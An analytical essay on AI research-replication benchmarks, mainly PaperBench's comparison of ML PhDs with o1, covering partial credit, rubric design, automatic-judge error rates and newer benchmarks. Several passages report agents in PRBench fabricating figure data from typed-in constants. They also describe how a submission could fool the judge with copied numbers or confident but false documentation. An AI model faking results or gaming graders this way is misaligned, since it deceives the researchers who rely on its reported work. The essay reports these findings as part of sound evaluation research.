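Some agents now work for days at a time. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR developed with the research group Epoch AI, an agent must rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original program, read the documentation and check its version against visible tests. To solve the task, its version must also pass hidden tests. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the first results in April 2026 as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks.

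The best-known example is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and the best AI versions failed one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The longest run it mentions lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

That 19-day run was on one of the largest programs and evidently failed, since The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model solved any of the largest tasks in the results released in June 2026. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of all tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests, so the agents had done a lot of useful work. Epoch AI limits each attempt on its current leaderboard to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that models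 read and write).

MirrorCode shows that agents can now make progress for far longer than o1 did, but its tasks suit long runs better than PaperBench's do. The original program is an exact specification that an agent can test its work against at any time, whereas a paper leaves details open, and an agent replicating it has to judge for itself whether its results are close enough. The models may also have seen the original programs in training. Epoch AI found that memorization did not dominate the results but could not rule out that it helped. Because the human times are estimates, MirrorCode cannot show whether or when people would overtake the agents.

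### Repeating the time course with a newer model

Nobody appears to have published how a newer model's PaperBench score changes over hours of work. Chen and colleagues gave their agents 24 hours per paper but reported only final scores.

A repeat would be fairly cheap because it could reuse the PhDs' scores. Three runs on each of the three papers, graded at the same five points as o1, would need 45 gradings, which would cost about $3,000 with the original judge at $66 each. The runs might cost much less than o1's did, since Chen and colleagues paid an average of $33 per paper for Codex with GPT-5.5. Judging by the OWE-Bench results, a current model would probably keep improving well past the first hour, but only a repeat on these papers could show whether the PhDs would still overtake it.

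## Scores for code, execution and results, and what partial credit does to the gap

The PhDs' 41.4% and o1's 26.6% combine credit for writing code, running it and matching the paper's results. Starace and colleagues also report a separate score for each type of leaf. The table compares the PhDs' best attempts with o1's 36-hour runs:

| Type of leaf | PhDs | o1 | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
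| Code Development | 72.4% | 42.4% | 30.0 | 1.7 |
| Execution | 20.4% | 7.4% | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Result Match | 8.9% | 1.4% | 7.5 | 6.4 |

Starace and colleagues conclude that models are good at writing lots of code but bad at integrating it, testing it and running it to get results. This was also true of the PhDs, though to a lesser degree. Their best attempts earned nearly three quarters of the credit for code but less than a tenth for results. Limited time and computing power may partly explain this.

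The human score for results depends on very few leaves. The rubrics for the three papers have 468 Code Development leaves, 221 Execution leaves and 43 Result Match leaves in total, and only seven of the Result Match leaves are for fre. If the Result Match leaves within each paper had equal weights, the human score of 8.9% would correspond to about three to five passes, and one more pass on fre would raise it by almost 5 points.

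### Points and ratios

Partial credit widens the gap between the PhDs and o1 in points but narrows it as a ratio. With the full rubric, the PhDs led by 14.8 points and scored 1.56 times as much as o1. If only Result Match leaves had counted, they would have led by 7.5 points and scored 6.4 times as much. This is because the PhDs' lead in points is four times as large for code as for results, while the ratio of their score to o1's is nearly four times as high for results.

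Two scores close to zero can't be many points apart, and a ratio can't be large if the lower score is already high. A perfect code score, for example, would have been only 2.4 times o1's. Odds, the share passed divided by the share failed, avoid both limits. The PhDs' odds were 3.6 times o1's for code, 3.2 times for execution and 6.9 times for results. By this measure, the PhDs were about as far ahead in running code as in writing it, and about twice as far ahead in matching results.

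The gap in points shows how much more of the work the PhDs completed, as the rubric values it. This is useful to someone who wants a first draft of a replication and plans to finish it by hand. Someone who wants to know whether a paper's findings hold up needs results, and should look at the ratio for Result Match leaves. That ratio has two parts:

6.4 ≈ 1.7 × 3.7

The PhDs earned 1.7 times as much credit for code as o1. For each point of code credit, they earned 3.7 times as much credit for results as o1 did. This breakdown is rough, because leaves for results do not correspond one to one with leaves for code, but it suggests that most of the PhDs' advantage in results came from what they did with their code after writing it.

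The ratio of 6.4 is also unstable because o1's score is so close to zero. In its 12-hour runs, o1 scored 0.0% on Result Match leaves, which would make the ratio infinite.

### Which papers the o1 scores cover

The overall ratio of 1.56 is lower than all three ratios in the table. If a replication score is a weighted average of the three type scores, with the same weights for the PhDs and o1, the overall ratio has to lie between 1.7 and 6.4. The likely explanation is that the PhDs' scores cover three papers and o1's cover all 20. In the table that Starace and colleagues published, only the human row is labeled as covering the three-paper subset.

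The overall scores can help check this, because they imply how much of the total weight code leaves carry. For the PhDs' type scores to produce 41.4% overall, code leaves must carry between 40% and 51% of the weight, depending on how Execution and Result Match leaves split the rest. For o1's type scores to produce 26.0%, its 36-hour average over all 20 papers, the code share must be between 53% and 60%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's BasicAgent runs, which also covered all 20 papers, give 57% to 59%. o1's type scores therefore fit the 20-paper pattern. With the weights that fit the PhDs, o1's type scores would give about 22% overall, well below the 26.6% it achieved on the three papers.

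The label and the arithmetic support the same interpretation, but this check isn't conclusive because weights differ between papers and could in principle produce the same mismatch.

If o1's scores cover 20 papers, the table overstates the PhDs' lead on the three papers they shared with o1. With weights that fit the PhDs' scores, the gaps in the table give an overall gap of 19 or 20 points, but the actual gap is 14.8. o1 must therefore have scored higher on the three papers than in the table for at least one type of leaf. If the whole difference was in code, o1's code score on those papers was about 51% to 55%, and the PhDs led on code by roughly 17 to 22 points instead of 30. The ratio of the PhDs' score to o1's is probably still larger for results than for code, but the exact ratios on the three papers are unknown.

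### How much of the human score is credit for code

By the same arithmetic, code accounts for an estimated share of roughly 70% to 90% of the 41.4% human score. If all the weight outside code belonged to Execution leaves, code would carry 40% of the weight and contribute 29.2 points, or 71% of the score. If it all belonged to Result Match leaves, code would carry 51% of the weight and contribute 37.1 points, or 90%. Both types have some weight, so the share is between these two figures. For o1's 26.0% on all 20 papers, the same method gives 87% to 98%.

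This is an approximation because it assumes that type scores combine linearly with the same weights for all three papers, which may not be true, depending on how the type scores were calculated. In the invented rubric used earlier, the leaf for experiment code has an effective weight of 0.15, out of 0.55 for all code leaves, so it accounts for 27% of the credit for code. If a grader instead deleted every leaf of the other two types and rescaled the tree, that leaf would have the whole weight of its branch and account for 60% of the credit for code.

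A separate calculation also suggests that code dominates the human score. Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's scores on the full benchmark and on PaperBench Code-Dev, the variant that grades only code:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5 points

A code score of 72.4% has since become a target for agents that only write code. At that score, the line predicts a full score of 37.6%, only 4 points below the PhDs' score. The prediction is rough because the correlation is weak and 72.4% is far above o1's average.

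### Arguments for and against partial credit

OpenAI argues that partial credit lets scores rise gradually as agents improve. The scores for results support this. Starace and colleagues tested ten combinations of model, scaffold and time limit. Five scored 0.0% on Result Match leaves, and none scored above 1.4%. A benchmark that counted only results could hardly have distinguished GPT-4o from o1, although o1 wrote far more correct code.

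Partial credit also gives some score to a careful replication that misses the reported number because of random variation, different hardware or a mistake in the original paper. Under a rubric made only of results, that replication would score the same as an empty submission.

The main objection to partial credit is that it rewards code that never produced a result. Someone replicating a paper wants to know whether its claims hold, and code alone isn't enough to tell them. Code can also look almost entirely right and still be useless. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics task in which an agent's program had the right structure but left out a factor of i, the imaginary unit, in one term. The omission made every value in the output array invalid, and the agent could not reproduce the figure. A detailed rubric for code could have given that program most of the points.

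Partial credit can also decide which agent scores higher. With BasicAgent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o1 on code, 35.4% to 19.5%, but o1 led on execution, 5.7% to 1.8%. Claude's lead on code put it ahead overall, 21.0% to 13.2%, so the overall score is a poor guide for a reader who cares mainly about getting experiments to run.

Partial credit is well justified for tracking progress, especially while agents are weak, but much less so when people read the total as the share of a paper replicated. A score of 41.4% made up mostly of code credit does not mean that the PhDs reproduced 41.4% of the findings.

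### Stricter grading in 2026

Three benchmarks from 2026 put more emphasis on results. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) replaces the many-leaf rubric with one result per paper, chosen in advance. Qiu and colleagues keep a weighted score for their physics tasks but give 60% of the weight to the accuracy of the output data. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports both a partial score and the share of tasks on which an agent earns more than 90% of the credit. PaperBenchX comes from UniPat AI, not from PaperBench's developer, and covers fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics.

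| | RECLAIM | PRBench | PaperBenchX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 machine-learning papers | 30 physics papers | 93 papers from 12 research areas |
| Full success | the chosen result, within a tolerance | over 90% on all four parts of the score | over 90% of the rubric |
| Best partial score | 5.1 out of 10 | 34% | 59% |
| Best rate of full success | 41%, 27% or 15%, depending on what the authors released | 0% | 14% |
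| Human score | none | none | none |

In RECLAIM, the chosen result comes from the experiment that needs the fewest resources among those that support the paper's central claim. For one paper on adapting image models, the agent has to reach 79.42% accuracy, within a tolerance, on a set of satellite images. Claude Sonnet 5 audits each run and traces the reported number back to the program that produced it, and a number copied from the paper scores zero.

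Salunkhe and colleagues grouped the papers by what their authors had released. Of the four agents tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced the most results when code, data and trained models were all available (41%) and when agents had to train the model themselves (27%). On papers with no code, Muse Spark 1.2 reproduced the most, with 15%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 12%. Papers with no code are the most like PaperBench, although RECLAIM agents have an easier start because they know which result to aim for. These top rates probably understate what the best agents can do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and they ran each agent only once per paper.

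PRBench gives data twice the weight of code, but its best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 43% for code and only 21% for data, so each contributed about 13 points to its total of 34%. Similar weights would not change the PaperBench comparison much. With 30% for code, 10% for execution and 60% for results, the type scores in the first table would give the PhDs 29.1% and o1 14.3%. The PhDs' total would be 2.0 times o1's, compared with about 1.9 times under PaperBench's approximate weights. Code would still supply three quarters of the PhDs' total, because both they and o1 scored so little on results.

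Setting a threshold for full success changes the gap much more. In PaperBenchX, GPT-6 Astra had the highest partial score, 59.1%, and Tencent's HY3 had the lowest, 27.5%. Astra fully reproduced 14.0% of the tasks and HY3 2.2%. Partial credit therefore widens Astra's lead from 11.8 to 31.6 percentage points but narrows the ratio of their scores from 6.5 to 2.1, much as it does for the PhDs and o1.

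Partial credit often narrows the ratio between agents' scores, but not always. Across all RECLAIM papers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 results and MiniMax-M2.7 reproduced 10, a ratio of 2.7, while their average audit scores differed by a factor of only 1.7. Among the papers where agents had to train the model, partial credit widened the ratio. The share of runs that earned at least a partial result ranged from 27% to 70% across agents, while the share of full reproductions ranged only from 15% to 27%.

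### From partial progress to a finished result

The 2026 results also show that a good partial score can be a poor predictor of whether an agent will finish. Wu and colleagues score modeling, execution and validation separately. Validation means analyzing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim. Agents scored at least 80% on both modeling and execution in 304 attempts, but only 53 of those (17%) passed the 90% threshold overall.

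Agents have become much better at running their code. In PaperBench, o1 scored 42% for code but 7% for execution, whereas in PaperBenchX, GPT-6 Astra scored 73% for modeling, 69% for execution and 53% for validation. The scores aren't directly comparable, because a PaperBenchX task covers one key experiment and comes with a specification of what to deliver. Still, the main obstacle now seems to be getting the right answer rather than getting code to run.

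Agents repeatedly failed to check their results. In 63 of RECLAIM's 400 runs, the agent rebuilt the method but never compared any part of it with the paper's numbers. Of these runs, 38 were on papers without released code. Unsuccessful attempts used only 29% of their allotted computing time on average. Qiu and colleagues similarly found that agents hardly ever traced a strange output back to the mistake behind it.

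Some agents in PRBench made up their data. In one task, an agent wrote most of a quantum system simulation but skipped a central step. It then drew the figures from decay curves with constants it had typed in. The files had the right format, but the values in several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. The agent could have earned partial credit for the parts it did write, so a grader needs to check where the numbers came from even when most of the code looks sound.

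### Missing human baselines

None of the three newer benchmarks reports how well people do under the same conditions as the agents. RECLAIM has no human reproductions, which Salunkhe and colleagues list as a limitation. In 76 runs, an agent carried out the method faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. Without human attempts, they can't tell whether an agent error, random variation or different hardware caused the mismatch.

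In work published in 2019, Edward Raff reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers (64%) without using their authors' code, compared with 15% for the best RECLAIM agent on papers with no code. The comparison is suggestive at most, because the papers, the conditions and the definition of success all differed.

Experts reproduced the target results for every task in PRBench and PaperBenchX, but only to create reference solutions for grading. These solutions show that the tasks are possible, but they can't be used as a human score. The experts helped choose the papers and define what counted as correct, so their own solutions would score close to 100% almost by definition. Comparing that with an agent's 14% would greatly exaggerate the human lead. A fair baseline would need other experts, working from the same materials as the agents and within a time limit.

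PaperBench has a baseline from ML PhDs, but they would have failed the stricter tests too. The chart of their progress only goes up to 50%, so none of their attempts came near the 90% that PaperBenchX requires. By that standard, neither the PhDs nor o1 would have reproduced any of the three papers, and the comparison would show no gap between them.

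## Rubric granularity and the errors of the automatic judge

People who write a rubric decide how finely to divide the work and how much credit each part earns. PaperBench's rubrics divide it into 8,316 leaves for the judge to grade. Both the division and the judge's mistakes affect how far ahead of o1 the PhDs appear to be.

### Leaf counts and weights

Starace and colleagues give these counts for the full benchmark and the human subset:

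| Rubric | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | All leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 papers | 3,674 | 4,076 | 566 | 8,316 |
| Human subset | 468 | 221 | 43 | 732 |
| all-in-one | 92 | 62 | 20 | 174 |
| fre | 306 | 124 | 7 | 437 |
| stay-on-topic | 70 | 35 | 16 | 121 |

Execution leaves are the largest group only because of pinn, a paper on training neural networks to solve physics equations. Its rubric has 1,815 of them. In the other 19 rubrics, Code Development leaves outnumber Execution leaves by 3,548 to 2,261. Rubrics range from 69 to 1,963 leaves, with a median of 192.

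Every paper counts equally in the headline score, so pinn has only 5% of the weight despite having 24% of all the leaves. In the human subset, fre has 60% of the leaves but accounts for a third of the score, and an average leaf in stay-on-topic counts 3.6 times as much as one in fre.

A branch's share of a paper's credit depends on its weight, not on how many leaves it has. If all the leaves in a paper had equal weight, code would carry about 60% of the weight in the human subset. The PhDs' scores by type of leaf imply that it carries only 40% to 51%, so the weights seem to shift credit from writing code towards running it and matching results.

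### How splitting a requirement changes the score

Splitting a requirement can still change a submission's score a great deal. Suppose one branch is worth a fifth of a paper's score and covers a single experiment. An agent writes all the code for it correctly but never runs it. If the branch has only one leaf, for the result, it scores 0. If the branch is split into eight code leaves, one execution leaf and one result leaf, all with equal weight, the same submission passes the eight code leaves and the branch scores 80%, which adds 16 percentage points to the total score.

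The branch is worth a fifth of the paper in both cases, but the replication score rises by 16 points. Much of this comes from giving the ten leaves equal weight. Grouping them by type first gives quite different scores:

| How the rubric grades the branch | Branch score | Points towards the replication score |
|---|---|---|
| One result leaf | 0% | 0 |
| Ten leaves of equal weight | 80% | 16 |
| Code, execution and result as three groups of equal weight | 33% | 6.7 |
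| The same three groups, with the result counting double | 25% | 5 |

A flat list gives code the most extra weight, because an engineer can easily name dozens of things that a program must do, while the result is often one number or one trend. The rubric for fre has 306 code leaves and seven result leaves, so it would test coding almost exclusively if its weights did not correct for this.

Splitting a leaf can also accidentally give that part of the work more credit, if the new leaves do not divide the old leaf's weight among them. If a parent has two leaves of weight 1, replacing one with ten leaves of weight 1 at the same level raises that part's share of the parent's credit from 1/2 to 10/11.

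Finer leaves also give partial credit for incomplete work of the same type. A leaf that requires ten correct settings fails if one is wrong, whereas ten separate leaves would give 90%. Splitting could favor either the PhDs or o1, because it helps when most of a component is right but not when the component is missing. The published scores do not show which kind of failure was more common for the PhDs or for o1.

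Rubrics written by language models seem to have a related problem. In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared such rubrics for paper reproduction with reference rubrics. The best of four generation methods produced scores that agreed with the reference scores almost as well as the human baseline did. But the generated rubrics were often too fine-grained and biased towards high scores. Excessive splitting could produce such a bias, as the example above shows, but so could other problems, such as requirements that are too easy.

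### Missing dependencies between leaves

Code has to work before an experiment can run, and the experiment has to run before its output can match the paper. PaperBench's rubrics record these dependencies only by listing earlier requirements before the ones that depend on them. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that this order does not specify which earlier requirements a leaf requirement depends on. They suggest that future rubrics could include a dependency graph.

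Because the judge grades each leaf separately, its decisions can contradict one another. It might fail the leaf for implementing a method and pass the leaf for that method's result. Both grades can be fair, since a small fault in the code may not change the overall trend. But the submission may also have reached the expected numbers using the wrong method.

The judge does not see the source code when it grades a Result Match leaf, so a program that wrote the expected numbers to a new file during the fresh run could pass. The leaves that grade the code for the same experiment should still fail. Starace and colleagues say they cannot rule out loopholes in the grading, and they leave tests with deliberately deceptive submissions to future work.

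A dependency graph could withhold credit for a result whose code had failed, but the judge's mistake on one leaf would also affect the leaves that depend on it. Suppose the judge passes 85% of correct leaves and makes its mistakes independently. A correct result that depends on two other correct leaves would then earn credit only 61% of the time (0.85³), instead of 85%.

### Grading whole branches at once

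Each leaf needs its own call to the judge, so a coarser rubric is cheaper to grade. Starace and colleagues tested this by pruning a rubric, which meant merging all the requirements in each subtree below a chosen depth into one long requirement. The judge gave each merged requirement a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. Pruning below depth 3 cut the cost to a tenth and gave nearly the same replication score as the full rubric.

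That result comes from a single submission, for a reinforcement learning paper called rice, and the researchers also saw cases where pruning worked badly. A similar total is also weak evidence of good grading, because scores that are too high on one branch and too low on another can still add up to the right total.

Pruning also leaves decisions about partial credit to the judge. In the example of the experiment that never ran, the weights set the code's value at 80%, 33% or 25% of the branch, but a judge that grades the whole branch at once has to choose its own figure. Starace and colleagues expect better models to grade larger pieces reliably, which would reduce the work of writing detailed rubrics.

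Small requirements seem to make grading more consistent. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 rubric items. Three judge models also agreed well, which *SWE Atlas* attributes to requirements that each cover one thing and make sense on their own. PaperBench's leaves are similarly narrow, but many make sense only alongside the paper and the requirements before them. Consistent verdicts can also be inaccurate, since a judge can repeat the same mistake.

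### How the judge grades a leaf

SimpleJudge asks o3-mini to describe what a correct solution would look like, compare the submission with that description, and then score it. GPT-4o extracts the score, 0 or 1, from the answer. Grading one submission takes about 50 million input tokens on average, or roughly 120,000 per leaf, partly because the judge receives the paper again for every leaf.

Two technical limits can make the judge miss correct work. When a submission is long, the judge chooses ten files to read after seeing only file names and folders, so it may never open a relevant file with an uninformative name. For Result Match leaves, the program selects text files likely to contain tables, such as CSV and JSON files. A submission that saves a result only as an image will probably get no credit for it unless the number also appears in the log or the documentation.

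### Agreement with human graders in JudgeEval

To measure the judge's accuracy, Starace and colleagues created a test called JudgeEval. It contains partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. The team wrote some from scratch and made others by modifying the original authors' code. Human experts graded every leaf, and the team compared the judge's decisions with the experts' grades.

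They report the agreement as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the leaves passed by the judge that the expert also passed. Recall is the share of the leaves passed by the expert that the judge also passed. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the judge passes 50 leaves, the expert passes 60, and 45 are on both lists, precision is 90%, recall is 75% and F1 is 0.82. Perfect agreement gives 1. The F1 scores below are averages over papers:

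| Judge | Overall | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |

o3-mini was the sensible choice, since it nearly matched o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. But it is least accurate on code, which probably supplied at least 70% of the PhDs' score and even more of o1's. Starace and colleagues consider 0.72 acceptable for tracking progress on code. The impressive 0.94 for results matters less to the overall comparison, because neither side earned many points there. It also rests on few decisions, perhaps 140 if the five rubrics have a typical number of Result Match leaves.

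Researchers wrote or adapted the replications in JudgeEval, so the test shows how well o3-mini grades such code. Its accuracy could be different on code from AI agents, which the benchmark is meant to grade.

### Newer judges of replication work

*SA-Bench* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 to rate reproduced code on a five-level scale for how faithfully it implements a paper's claims. People checked 200 of these scores and agreed with about 87% of them. Most disagreements were over whether a core mechanism was incomplete (0.5) or missing (0.25). The checkers may have been more inclined to agree because they were verifying existing scores rather than grading the code themselves.

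Whether people agree with one another is a separate question. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) measured that agreement for Replica, a set of 310 tasks drawn from 100 papers. In each task, an agent has an hour to reproduce one figure without seeing the original.

Replica's rubrics are much coarser than PaperBench's. Claude Opus 4.7 writes one for each task, always covering five areas: the figure's resemblance to the original, support for the paper's claim, the soundness of the experiment, use of the computing budget, and scientific integrity. The judge is OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5. It has ten minutes to explore the agent's files and can rerun the code, which SimpleJudge cannot do. It scores each area from 0 to 1, and the attempt's score is the average.

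For the validation, 19 people who had or were working towards a PhD ranked six attempts at each task they saw, producing 76 rankings over ten tasks. Falck and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, the share of pairs of attempts that appear in the same order in both rankings is (1 + tau) / 2.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
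|---|---|---|
| Replica's judge and people | 0.19 | 60% |
| A judge with one general prompt for all tasks, and people | 0.15 | 58% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Two gradings by Replica's judge | 0.66 | 83% |

These figures support a weaker claim than Falck and colleagues' conclusion that their judge reliably captures human taste. On pairs that the two judges ordered differently, people sided with Replica's judge 63% of the time, which is not a statistically significant majority (p = 0.109). However, the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which the two judges disagreed, so agreement with people is probably better on ordinary tasks.

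The judge's large margins look more trustworthy. In a second study, 11 people ranked attempts by Claude, Codex and Faraday, the agent that Falck and colleagues trained. The study used only cases where the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both rivals. People ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings (71%), when chance would give a third. Because the study had no cases where the judge preferred Claude or Codex, it cannot show whether the judge is biased towards Faraday.

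JudgeEval treats the experts' grades as correct. Experts should agree with each other more often about a narrow leaf than about a whole replication, but some of the disagreements with the judge that lowered its F1 to 0.83 may still be the experts' mistakes.

### How judge errors shrink the gap

The effect of the judge's errors on the gap depends on two rates. Let t be the share of correct leaves that the judge passes and f the share of incorrect leaves that it passes. If s is the score that a perfect judge would give, and the errors are unrelated to the leaves' weights, then on average

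observed score = t × s + f × (1 − s) = f + (t − f) × s

If both rates are the same for the PhDs and o1, f cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

observed gap = (t − f) × true gap

If the judge's error rates are the same for both groups, its errors make the PhDs' lead look smaller than it is. With t = 0.85 and f = 0.15, the observed gap is 0.70 times the true one, so the observed 14.8 points would correspond to a true gap of about 21. The PhDs' score would fall from 41.4% to 37.7% and o1's from 26.6% to 16.6%, which would raise the ratio between them from 1.56 to about 2.3.

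These rates are realistic for some judges. *An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation* (2026) tested an AI agent that checks the code and data published with research papers. The agent agreed with people on 81.5% of the criteria they had marked as passed and 85.8% of those they had marked as failed, so t was about 0.82 and f was at most 0.14.

But an f of 0.15 is probably too high for PaperBench's judge. At that error rate, even a submission with nothing correct in it would score about 15%, yet GPT-4o scored only 7.7% on Code Development leaves, and o1 scored 1.4% on Result Match leaves after 36 hours. So the judge must be good at rejecting work that is plainly missing, and most of its false passes are probably on code that looks right but isn't. With f = 0.05 and t still 0.85, the true gap would be 18.5 points.

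JudgeEval's F1 scores don't determine the judge's error rates, because F1 also depends on how much of the work is correct. A judge that passes 85% of correct leaves and 15% of incorrect ones has an F1 of 0.85 if half the leaves are correct, but only 0.53 if a tenth are. If the F1 of 0.72 for code meant that the judge passed 72% of correct leaves and 28% of incorrect ones, the PhDs' true code score would be 101%, which is impossible.

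Errors also add random variation to the scores. With t = 0.85 and f = 0.15, the average over the human subset has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, assuming that all leaves within a paper have equal weight and the errors are independent. The real figure is probably higher because the judge reads the same files for many leaves, so one misreading could affect dozens of them.

### Unequal errors on the two sides

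The gap can shrink or grow if the judge treats the PhDs' work differently from o1's. The table starts from true scores of 38% and 17%, with t = 0.85 and f = 0.15 for both sides, and then changes one rate by 10 points:

| Change | PhDs' observed score | o1's observed score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 26.9% | 14.7 |
| Judge passes more of o1's incorrect leaves (f = 0.25) | 41.6% | 35.2% | 6.4 |
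| Judge passes fewer of the PhDs' correct leaves (t = 0.75) | 37.8% | 26.9% | 10.9 |
| Judge passes more of the PhDs' incorrect leaves (f = 0.25) | 47.8% | 26.9% | 20.9 |

False passes on o1's work have the largest effect because most of its leaves are incorrect, which gives the judge many chances to pass one wrongly. Agents often write tidy code with confident comments and documentation, and the judge reads the documentation for every leaf, so it may accept a false description of what the code does. The PhDs could also lose credit if their repositories were larger and the relevant code was not in the ten files that the judge read. But PhDs who understood a paper well may have written code that looked convincing even where it was wrong. Without human grades for the actual submissions, nobody can tell which effect was strongest.

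Some evidence from another field suggests that automatic judges handle human and AI work differently. *BenGER* (2026) tested language models on legal reasoning in German law and compared a GPT-5.4-mini judge with an expert. The judge met the benchmark's standard for replacing a human reviewer on solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written by models. The correlation between judge and expert on whether the result was correct was 0.76 for human solutions and 0.62 for model solutions. These figures come from few reviewers, and a lower correlation does not show whether the judge favors human or AI work.

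The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, might also favor OpenAI's o1. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, found no such preference in newer models. Over 303 attempts, an agent running Claude Fable 5.1 trailed one running GPT-6 Astra by 11.3 points with an OpenAI judge and by 11.6 with Fable as the judge. This makes a strong preference less likely in PaperBench, but *MBABench-2.0* didn't test o3-mini.

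Human grading would remove most of this uncertainty. In their cost comparison, Starace and colleagues assume that grading one submission by hand takes 12 hours and costs $1,200. At that rate, grading six submissions, the PhDs' three final ones and one by o1 for each of the same three papers, would cost about $7,200, or more if grading took as long as it did in the early trials.

### Changes of judge

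A score from a new judge is not directly comparable with one from o3-mini, even if the new judge is better. Suppose a new judge still passes 85% of correct leaves (t = 0.85) but wrongly passes only 5% of incorrect ones, down from 15%. The same submission, with a true score of 38%, would fall from 41.6% to 35.4%.

Shifts of this size occur. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of how well models follow complex instructions, had three judges score the same saved responses from 14 models. The average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The difference in pass rate between the most lenient and strictest judges was nearly four times the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, two successive models.

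In *MBABench-2.0*, the stronger judge graded more strictly but ranked the three tested agents in the same order. Changing the judge may therefore matter little when the same judge grades everyone. It matters more in PaperBench, because the PhDs' 41.4% comes from o3-mini, while later studies have used other judges, such as GPT-5.4 in Chen and colleagues' study. Agents graded by a stricter judge than o3-mini would look worse relative to the PhDs than they are, and a more lenient judge would have the opposite effect.

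Regrading the PhDs' final submissions with the new judge would fix this. It would cost about $200 at o3-mini's price and require access to the PhDs' repositories.

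## The claim that DeepCode beats the human experts

In December 2025, a team at the University of Hong Kong claimed that its AI agent, DeepCode, had outperformed the PhDs. *DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent scored 75.9% (±4.5) on the human subset, compared with 72.4% for the best human attempts. The agent averaged 73.5% on all 20 papers.

All these scores are for code alone. The PhDs' 72.4% is their score on Code Development leaves, and DeepCode was scored on PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the fresh run. Nobody checked whether DeepCode's code reproduced any results. At most, the scores show that DeepCode wrote slightly more of the required code than the PhDs did.

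### How DeepCode works

A paper and a growing repository soon contain more text than a language model can use well at once. DeepCode therefore condenses the material at each stage.

DeepCode first splits the paper by its headings so that agents can look up one section at a time. One agent maps out the paper's contributions and experiments, and another collects the algorithms, equations and settings. A third combines their notes into a plan that lists the files to write, what each must contain and the order to write them in. The coding agents then work from the plan instead of the paper.

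DeepCode then writes one file at a time. After finishing a file, it stores a short summary of what the file does and how it connects to the others, and clears the code from the model's context. For the next file, the model receives only the plan and the relevant summaries. It can also look up examples in related repositories, such as those of works the paper cites. Finally, DeepCode looks for missing files, runs the program on test data and repairs errors.

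The summaries seem to matter most. Li and colleagues tested a version that dropped old messages when the context filled up, much as BasicAgent does. On three papers, it scored 33% to 43%, compared with 70% to 92% with summaries. On two others, the summaries added 10 points. This supports the idea that o1 stalled partly because it lost the record of its earlier work.

Looking up related code made almost no difference with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the headline scores, but it raised the scores of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash by up to 70%. DeepCode's results also depended heavily on the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored between 48% and 57% on the papers in the human subset, far below the PhDs, and it beat them only with a newer model than any they could have used.

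### The nine runs behind the lead

Li and colleagues ran DeepCode three times on each paper. The averages below are recalculated from their individual scores:

| Paper | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fre | 84.4% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 84.4% |
| all-in-one | 76.9% | 74.7% | 75.9% | 75.8% | 76.9% |
| stay-on-topic | 73.4% | 80.0% | 62.6% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Average | 78.2% | 79.0% | 72.9% | 76.7% | 80.4% |

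The nine runs average 76.7%, a figure that also appears in the appendix to *DeepCode*. The main text gives 75.9%, which is the average of the three means printed there, but two of those means are lower than the averages of the runs listed beside them. DeepCode's lead over the human experts was therefore probably 4.3 points, not 3.5.

The 3.5-point lead is smaller than the stated error of 4.5 points, but Li and colleagues don't define that error. In their table of individual runs, the column labeled as the standard error contains standard deviations, which are 1.7 times as large as standard errors for three runs. If the ±4.5 is also a measure of spread, it overstates the uncertainty in DeepCode's average. The standard error calculated from the nine runs is about 1.7 points, so a repeat would probably put DeepCode above 72.4% again.

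The human score is much less certain, because it rests on one attempt per paper. If the code scores of different PhDs on the same paper have standard deviation σ, the average of three best-of-three scores varies between trials with

standard deviation ≈ 0.75σ / √3 ≈ 0.43σ

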